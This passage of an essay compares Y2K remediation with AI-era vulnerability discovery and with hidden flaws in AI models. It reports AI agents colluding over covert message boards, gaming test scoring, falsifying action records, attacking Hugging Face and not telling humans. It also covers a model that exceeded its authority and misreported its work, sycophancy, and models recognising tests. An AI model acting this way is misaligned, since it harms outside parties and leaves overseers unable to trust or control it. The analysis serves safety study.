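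People could not check the results as fast as the model produced them. ITPro's *Cybersecurity in the age of Mythos* reports 23,000 possible flaws from six or seven weeks of testing, 6,202 of them ranked high or critical. Developers had verified and sorted about 1,900 of those 6,202, or 31 per cent. If these second-hand figures are right, finding flaws was probably no longer the slowest step.

The public count of flaws also rose quickly. Researchers and suppliers number disclosed flaws in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which gained about 45,000 entries in 2025. In June 2026, FIRST, an association of security incident response teams, expected about 66,000 new entries for the year, according to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026), citing The Register, reports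 that the year's total passed 100,000 on 13 November.

Nobody knows exactly how much of the increase is due to AI. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found a large jump in reports around the time of the Mythos announcement. The security firm VulnCheck counted 1,061 flaws explicitly credited to AI in the first half of the year, but its head of coordinated disclosure, Josh Bressers, says AI is undeniably behind most of the rise, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025* (2026). The count and his claim could both be right if most finders do not record which tools they used. Some of the increase also comes from organisations adding old flaws to the catalogue.

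Suppliers have issued far more security fixes in 2026 than the year before. Google released 3,686 for the desktop version of its Chrome browser between January and October, compared with 270 in all of 2025. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, about 14 times its monthly average for the previous year. Customers don't have to repair the software themselves, but Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) notes that companies often have to test each update before installing it, in case it interferes with other software.

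### How publishing a flaw can bring an attack forward

The date of the rollover was fixed, so publicising the Y2K flaw could not bring it forward. Readers of de Jager's 1993 article "Doomsday 2000" still had six years, and a supplier who described a date fault could only help its customers prepare. A security flaw usually does harm only when somebody attacks it, so publishing it may prompt an attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Fronter AI Models Like Mythos and GPT-Cyber Mean for Modern Cybersecurity* explains that organisations can take months to patch even a critical flaw, and that some attackers rush to use a newly disclosed flaw before the patch is installed.

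VulnCheck published 14 flaws in the XWEB EVO, a controller that supermarkets use for refrigeration. One of VulnCheck's decoy systems recorded an attempted attack 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in the US national database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for the device in March, so owners could only keep it off the open internet and plan to replace it.

The table shows why the delay before an attack matters. It assumes that 1,000 machines share a flaw, that the patch comes out on the day of publication, and that owners patch half of the remaining machines every 30 days. The number still exposed after *t* days is 1,000 × ½^(*t*/30). The patching rate is invented, but the delays are reported figures. The two medians come from VulnCheck, and the 24-hour average comes from the security firm Recorded Future, as quoted in Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record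 software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026).

| Delay before the first attack | Machines still exposed |
|---|---|
| 120 days (VulnCheck's median for 2025) | 63 |
| 80 days (VulnCheck's median for early 2026) | 157 |
| 24 hours (Recorded Future's average for 2026) | 977 |
| 1 hour 40 minutes (the refrigeration controller) | 998 |

The two firms disagree so widely that they are probably measuring different things, but both found that attackers had become faster.

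Keeping a flaw secret gives developers time to fix it only if nobody else finds it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, have seen several cases in which a second researcher independently found a flaw that AI had already identified. They therefore plan to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Kundu's *Linus Torvalds is fed up with AI-generated bug reports* says that Torvalds, who leads the development of the Linux operating system, complained of the same duplication. Even a patch released without explanation can reveal the flaw, because Mythos can examine the change and work out how to attack unpatched machines.

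Officials can set deadlines for these flaws, but they have to do it one flaw at a time. In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) dropped its fixed time limits for patching and told organisations to deal first with flaws that attackers were using and machines open to the internet. On 9 November it gave federal agencies three days to patch an OpenSSH flaw that let attackers log in to some systems with any sufficiently long password. Attackers were already using the flaw when CISA set that deadline.

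### Why more flaws have not meant as many more attacks

Attackers use only a small share of discovered flaws. In 2025, CISA confirmed that attackers had used 245 flaws. In roughly the first ten months of 2026, it confirmed 283, an increase of 16 per cent, while the number of published flaws rose by 87 per cent over the same periods. Defenders often found the flaw first. Google's staff, for example, reported 401 of the 433 flaws that one Chrome update fixed in July.

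VulnCheck's figures are less reassuring. Bressers counted 1,363 exploited flaws in 2026, according to The Business Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). CyberScoop gives VulnCheck's figure for 2025 as 422. This threefold difference may overstate the increase, because the 2025 figure covers only flaws published that year and the 2026 figure may include older ones. Clubic reports that the exploited share has stayed at about 1.4 per cent. If so, the number of exploited flaws has roughly doubled along with the total.

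ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* cites a report by the telecommunications company Verizon that found exploited flaws had overtaken stolen passwords as the main way into victims' systems. Evidence of an attack can also take months to surface. The 2026 figures support the claim that discovery need not lead to attack, but they are too early to show that attacks will stay rare.

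CISA keeps a list of exploited flaws, which helps organizations decide what to patch first. By mid-October, it included only 26 Microsoft flaws for 2026, although the company had already fixed more than 4,000 that year. A researcher at the security firm Fortra advised customers to patch those 26 first. The list comes too late for the first victims, because CISA can add a flaw only after someone has attacked it. In 1997, by contrast, GAO could rank systems by when they would first fail, before any of them did.

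There are some signs that the flood is easing, but not enough to establish a trend. Microsoft's monthly total fell to nearly 1,100 in November. In one part of Linux, developers received more fixes written by AI than reports of new bugs. *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that Torvalds thought this might be the start of a turnaround, but said most other areas had not reached that point. Later in November, however, he called a test release of the next Linux version "huge".

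### The outages of mid-November

Between 12 and 17 November, several large organisations lost important computer services, and many people blamed rushed patches. Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages* and NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* report the explanations given for most of the outages. Head Topics' *String of tech outages hits Microsoft, FAA, United, JPMorgan, Apple, Marriott* covers the outage at the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service.

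| Organisation | Start | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | 12 November | Dormant defect in gateway servers, then a shift in traffic |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 13 November | New router flooded the network with connection signals |
| Workday | 13 November | Test of a backup site, which connected to live databases |
| JPMorgan Chase | 16 November | Software bug in a hardware system |
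| Apple | 17 November | Internal update |
| NSA | 17 November | Security patches, according to the director of national intelligence |

Only the NSA's outage has an official explanation that clearly involves security patches. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not restarted properly after patching that followed an October alert about PHP, a programming language that many websites use. He also told Congress that nothing so far indicated the outages were related.

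Microsoft blamed the outage on a change it had begun installing in July. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that the company's load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and older machines with fewer processor cores. The defect took effect when newer servers were under heavy traffic while about 14 per cent of capacity was off for maintenance. Setting a clock forward would not have exposed it. International Business Times' *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the defect was in an earlier fix, but Microsoft has not said what that fix was for. The change ran for more than three months before causing trouble, so the outage is poor evidence that an emergency patch was installed too quickly.

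Several prominent people still suspect a connection between the outages and the rush to fix flaws. Singh, in *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, quotes Senator Mark Warner, who said organisations were under pressure to apply several updates at once, and Anne Neuberger, a former national security official, who said only that she suspected this had happened at the NSA. Hurried fixes could plausibly cause outages. Torvalds warned in late November that bugs that stay hidden for years are subtle, and that fixes for them may be faulty too because they touch something subtle, according to Linux Stans' *Why Linus Torvalds Is Furious About an AI-Heavy Linux Pull* (2026). Faulty Y2K repairs had also brought down systems that were working. But organisations in 1999 could freeze their software for a few months once they had tested it, while a company that did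 so in November 2026 would have left newly published flaws open to attack.

### Is this a new Y2K?

*"Patchpocalypse"* (International Business Times, 2026), an article for investors written with the help of Anthropic's Claude, compares the current rush to patch software with Y2K, mainly as a source of spending. It notes that Y2K spending ended when 2000 arrived, but the current search for flaws has no deadline because AI models keep getting better at finding them.

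Y2K is a useful precedent for the owners' daily work. They again need to know what software they run, choose what to repair first, test the repairs and find enough people. Bank of America, for example, brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found.

The Y2K precedent is less useful for predicting what will fail, or when. Y2K was one kind of mistake with a common trigger. The more than 100,000 flaws disclosed in 2026 include many kinds of mistake in different products, and most of them may never cause harm. The larger danger of simultaneous failure comes from a single flaw in a widely used product, which an attacker could exploit on many machines at once. The search for flaws may also not be as endless as the article assumes, since each repair removes an old flaw. Whether the total falls depends on how many flaws better models can still find and how many new ones programmers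 and AI tools add.

Some warnings now come with a date. Hendrix and Faler cite a newspaper report that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, expected a "vulnerability tsunami" within a few months, too soon for operators to patch critical infrastructure. He may be right, but system owners cannot plan around that forecast the way they planned around the Y2K rollover.

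## Preparing for an unknown flaw in an AI model

In 2026, once AI had found a security flaw, a programmer could read the faulty lines of code and correct them. An AI model's own behaviour can also be flawed, and its developer may not know until the model does harm.

### Why copies of a model share its flaws

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the later stages of this training. The developer shows the model examples of good answers, then rates the model's own answers to prompts. The ratings are used to adjust the weights so that highly rated kinds of answer become more likely, so if the ratings happen to favour flattery, the model learns to flatter.

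The developer then runs the same weights on many computers at once. An AI agent is a model that carries out a long task with tools such as a command line. A thousand agents with the same weights can all have the same flaw, just as every PC with the Award 4.50 BIOS rejected dates after 1999. The agents' behaviour still varies, because each one has its own instructions, reads different material and chooses its words partly at random. The BIOS failed every time the date was after 1999, whereas a flaw in a model usually only makes some kind of bad behaviour more likely.

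### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and each was supposed to work alone.

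ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, the specified weakness cannot be exploited. Agents stuck on these impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Some noticed that the internal store they downloaded software from also showed other agents' downloads. On the evening of 8 July, one of them created a directory there and named it with a request for help, and others replied with directory names of their own.

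*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Most of the attackers were trying to find out how ExploitGym would score them, to pass tasks they could not solve.

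The investigators spent six days at OpenAI. The company did not pay them, but it chose the period they examined and could remove confidential details from their report. The agreed questions did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

### What the agents shared and what they learned from one another

The 700 attackers are not 700 separate pieces of evidence for a shared flaw, because they could read one another's messages.

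Some agents reached the same idea separately. The agent that started the main message board did not know that others had set up a different one five hours earlier. Two agents invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without contact. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models involved had been building unauthorised message boards since at least May. One researcher said OpenAI had trained agents to work together in certain cases, which might explain why they kept building them.

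The agents also had similar tasks and used the same software store, which may have led them to the same ideas. But the habit appeared in more than one model. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public.

Influence is easier to see in the choice of target. Early on 11 July, one agent found a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server, and a second agent reproduced the method and posted it. About 20 per cent of the agents on the board were then taking part in the attack, and the share soon passed 90 per cent. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that the attack was outside its task, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

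The investigators had an AI model sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. The model recorded an interest in the scoring system for 97 agents, an assignment or division of labour for 25, and a wish to help other agents for 21. The categories overlap, and nobody checked the sorting in detail. Almost all the agents seem to have had the same motive of their own, but the figures understate influence because these agents had still learned the method from the board.

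Agents could also influence each other to hold back. One agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but another vetoed the plan as social engineering (tricking a person into helping), and the first agent obeyed.

The best evidence of a shared flaw may be that the agents did not tell a human what was going on. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered doing so, but none did.

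Communication can also turn a rare discovery into a mass failure. Suppose each agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a method of attack by itself. Among 1,200 isolated agents, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ = 70 per cent,

but probably only one or two agents would ever use it. If the agents share a message board and the same willingness to cheat, nearly all of them can.

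One way to separate the two causes is to give the same tasks to copies that really are isolated and count how many attack anyone. The investigators could not do this with the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. On the available evidence, the willingness to cheat looks largely shared, while the target and speed of the attack came from influence.

Most copies never joined the board. If OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents and spread the tasks evenly, at least 6,000 had impossible tasks, five times the number that used the board. Many of the others may not have found it, so their absence does not show that they would have refused.

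### Searching for a flaw that has no line of code

A Y2K team could search source code for names such as INVOICE-DATE to find where a program handled dates. A developer can read all of an AI model's weights but can't search them this way for the cause of flattery, because the weights have no labels and contain no written rule for when to flatter.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had a written rule against this, and Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that its specification for model behaviour has a section on sycophancy. But the specification describes only what OpenAI wants the model to do, whereas a programmer can find out what a payroll program does by reading its code.

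Developers can search a model's output only for things they have thought of. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests required before releasing an update measured it. The results of the tests they did run were generally good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later admitted that this was the wrong decision. Staff at the Sheffield laboratory had likewise trusted their Y2K check over a nurse's observations.

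Searching a model's output produces errors much like those of the date scanners. The search for agents that considered telling a human returned ten, of which at least four were false alarms. Results can also depend heavily on the criteria. The share of agents that showed an interest in tampering with their own records was 20 per cent under strict criteria and around 50 per cent under looser ones.

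Developers can also look inside a model to a limited extent. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that use the model's internal activity to detect cyber abuse. These classifiers can help against a danger the company has already identified, but they would not have found sycophancy.

### Triggers that nobody had listed

Y2K testers could list their trigger dates on one page. The attack on Hugging Face required a combination of conditions: impossible tasks, a software store where agents could leave messages, enough computing time to run for days, and a mistaken assumption.

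The agents had read the research paper on ExploitGym and assumed that a second model would examine their records and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. Instead they spent days trying to get round the nonexistent check. A tester would have had little reason to try this combination beforehand.

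OpenAI thinks the GPT-4o update also went wrong because of a combination of changes. Changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data had each looked beneficial separately, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI had to test only the combination it meant to release, not all 1,023 that ten such changes can form. It tested that combination but didn't measure sycophancy.

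### Tests that a model can recognise

The agents in ExploitGym had instructions that set out what they had to do to pass, so they could tell they were in a test, unlike a payroll program with its clock set forward. Many of them tried to manipulate the result.

The investigators read the records of about 1,300 agents. At least 96, or about 7 per cent, had falsified part of the record, for example by making it show one command while another ran. All the cases found were small, obvious trials. The sample consisted of agents involved with the board or the attack, so the rate among all the agents was probably lower. The figure also measures how agents responded to a test they knew about, not how often a model can tell a disguised test from ordinary use.

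If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, passing every test is weaker evidence of a low failure rate. Under the earlier rule, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n* after *n* passes. If the model recognises all but a share *u* of the tests, only that share counts, and the limit rises to about 3/(*un*). After 1,000 passes, the limit is 0.3 per cent if the model recognises no tests, but 1.5 per cent if it recognises four out of five.

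OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If each of them gave the model one chance to fail, a 1.5 per cent failure rate would produce 7.5 million failures. If the model recognised every test, even a million passes would not put an upper limit on its failure rate in real use.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by watching models do real work. OpenAI says it monitors complete runs, including written reasoning, of GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, and similar models inside the company. The agents in July tried to falsify their actions but seemed unconcerned about their reasoning, perhaps because OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. This made the reasoning a useful record, but future models might tamper with it.

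### Checking that a repair worked

OpenAI had made one repair shortly before the attack. On 26 June an agent gained administrator access to the software store, which agents were already using to leave one another messages. After heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI dealt with the vulnerability and replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased the messages. New agents started work on the evening of 7 July, and within 20 hours some were communicating again. By 13 July agents had regained administrator access.

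OpenAI had closed a hole in the store, but its agents still tended to look for others. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months, whereas a programmer who had found a two-digit year already knew the cause.

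Retraining a model to improve one behaviour can worsen another. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model was less "lazy" than before when a task became difficult, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools unsafely and failed to report its actions accurately.

OpenAI shelved the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model on 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work (quoted in Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

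OpenAI detected the decline by comparing the model with its predecessor, much as Y2K testers ran the old and repaired versions of a program on the same data. This method carries over to AI better than most because nobody needs to know how the flaw arose, but it detects only behaviour that someone measures. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse in two safety evaluations, but that the original account did not name them.

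### Withdrawing a model from everyone at once

An AI company can correct a fault for all its users far more easily than most organisations could in Y2K. By Sunday 27 April 2025, OpenAI could see that the GPT-4o update was behaving badly. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, which removed much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users did not have to install anything, whereas crews had to repair New York's parking meters one by one in 2020.

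OpenAI could decide on its own to fix the fault, whereas in Y2K each system's owner had to decide what to do. The same central control had let OpenAI spread the fault to its users in two days.

Restoring an earlier version works only if that version lacks the flaw. Owners of old business software usually had no such version, because their programs had always stored two-digit years. An AI developer would have the same problem if a flaw went unnoticed through several generations of a model.

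Developers also cannot recall models that people have downloaded to their own computers. OpenAI postponed the release of a downloadable model in July 2025 for more safety tests, according to PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* (2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", quoted in The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. A developer can publish a corrected version, but everyone who downloaded the original then has to install it.

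A company that runs a model on its own computers can keep far better records than Y2K teams had. The program in Sheffield left no explanation of why it had given a woman the wrong age, while the Hugging Face investigators could read the agents' reasoning. But many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for the three investigators to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free.

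About 5 per cent of the agents under investigation ran the same model. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. When the investigators had a second copy review the case, it replied that the summary might have overstated the concern, since other agents had approved the plan.

Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A model that inspects its own copies may share the flaw it is looking for, just as a backup computer running the same program as the main one shares its bugs.

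### Conditions in place of a date

No one can predict when an unknown flaw will appear, so some developers have adopted conditions under which they must stop. An early edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes company policies that call for halting development and release if safeguards are inadequate.

The table shows four occasions when OpenAI held back work in 2026. The August entries draw on two Axios articles, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) and *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), and on OpenAI's own account. The September entries draw on Mint.

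| Date | Reason | What OpenAI held back | Condition for going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in GPT-6 Astra | Internal work that did not meet stricter security rules | Meeting those rules |
| August | Safety concerns after the finding about Astra | Some model work, including a large training run | New safety and security requirements; the large run restarted on 28 August |
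| 25 September | An agent in training had reached a public chatbot | Training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | Further precautions |
| 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra exceeded its authority and misreported its work | The October release | No specific test announced |

Release conditions have one clear advantage over the Y2K deadline. A Y2K team that fell behind had to leave some systems unrepaired, but OpenAI could give up its October release date.

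A condition on further training also changes the incentive to wait. The manager of a payroll program in 1985 saved money every year he left it alone. A developer that can't continue training until it meets the condition loses time every day, so it has a reason to start work on the problem immediately. It has an equally strong reason to weaken the condition or to decide too early that the condition has been met. A developer that sets its own conditions can do either, unlike the managers preparing for Y2K, who could not change the date of the rollover.

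Competing AI companies also face different conditions. Axios reports that OpenAI announced its August pause days after Anthropic insisted that its own safety measures were strong enough that it did not need to slow down. Both companies might have been right about their own models, but customers and governments had no common date or test for judging them. A company that pauses may lose business to one that continues.

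A safety case would at least put the reasons in a form others can examine. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A rule could require developers to produce one before they continue training, but the safety case would then have to cover what the model might do inside the company before release.

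Suppose OpenAI had needed a safety case for its ExploitGym runs. The case would have depended on the claim that the agents could not communicate. A reviewer could have asked for evidence, and a search of earlier training records would have turned up message boards going back to May. OpenAI could then have seen that the claim was wrong without having to foresee an attack on Hugging Face.

But a safety case can cover only the hazards that the people who write or review it think of. It is also harder to prove wrong than a Y2K certificate, because the rollover soon tested every claim of compliance, while a flawed safety case might go unchallenged until an unusual combination of conditions arose. A required safety case would therefore be most useful if someone outside the company could reject it, as the SEC could stop unprepared brokers from doing business.

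Some outside rules already apply. In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework explaining how its safety practices fit California's law on advanced AI and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). The framework makes the company's commitments easier to check, but it is still the company's own account of them.

Someone also has to act quickly when a model breaks a condition. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company did not stop the training run until about two and a half hours later. Thousands of copies of a model can act in that time, and time zones would not stagger their failures as they did with Y2K.

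### Encouraging precedent or false alarm

The forum post *Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment* presents Y2K as a success that people should hope to repeat with advanced AI. Its author, who works on software maintenance, contrasts Y2K with Covid-19, for which he gives humanity "a solid F" in global coordination. He thinks Y2K shows that countries can recognise a coming disaster, agree on sensible measures and prevent most of the harm.

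Commenters on the post suggest several reasons for the success. Y2K had an end date and no adversary, so a bank that had repaired its systems did not have to fear a new form of the problem. Companies had about three years to find money and hire programmers, while governments had about three weeks to decide what to do about Covid and then had to keep their measures going. One commenter thinks the clock tests were decisive.

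The discussion also compares Y2K with acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, which companies could address with a single investment made any time over several years. It treats greenhouse gases as a mixed case because some of the work never ends. AI is closer to the mixed case because developers must repeat their tests on each new model's weights.

Quiggin and other sceptics draw nearly the opposite lesson from Y2K, that people can become far more alarmed than the evidence justifies. For example, early forecasts of failures in embedded chips proved far too high.

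A sceptic could make the same objection to some of the findings about AI. Among the 96 agents that falsified their records, the investigators found only small trials. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to measure the agents' full ability. The investigators thought those safeguards would probably have stopped many steps in the attack, so the share of agents that joined it is a poor guide to how often the public versions would do anything similar.

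The objection is weaker when applied to the attack as a whole. The agents stole real passwords and private data from a company that had no part in the test, whereas most of the faulty chips would only have shown or printed a wrong date.

The forum post is right that companies and governments can make enormous repairs before most of the harm occurs. But this is weak evidence that they will do so for AI, which mostly lacks the advantages the post's readers identify. The sceptics' lesson is also hard to apply to AI. A company that doubted the Y2K warnings could run a clock test, but an AI developer has no equally reliable way to show that a warning is exaggerated.

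Better published figures would help settle the disagreement. Kraft reported both how many controllers it had tested and how many had failed, so readers could work out a failure rate. The press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra give neither number.
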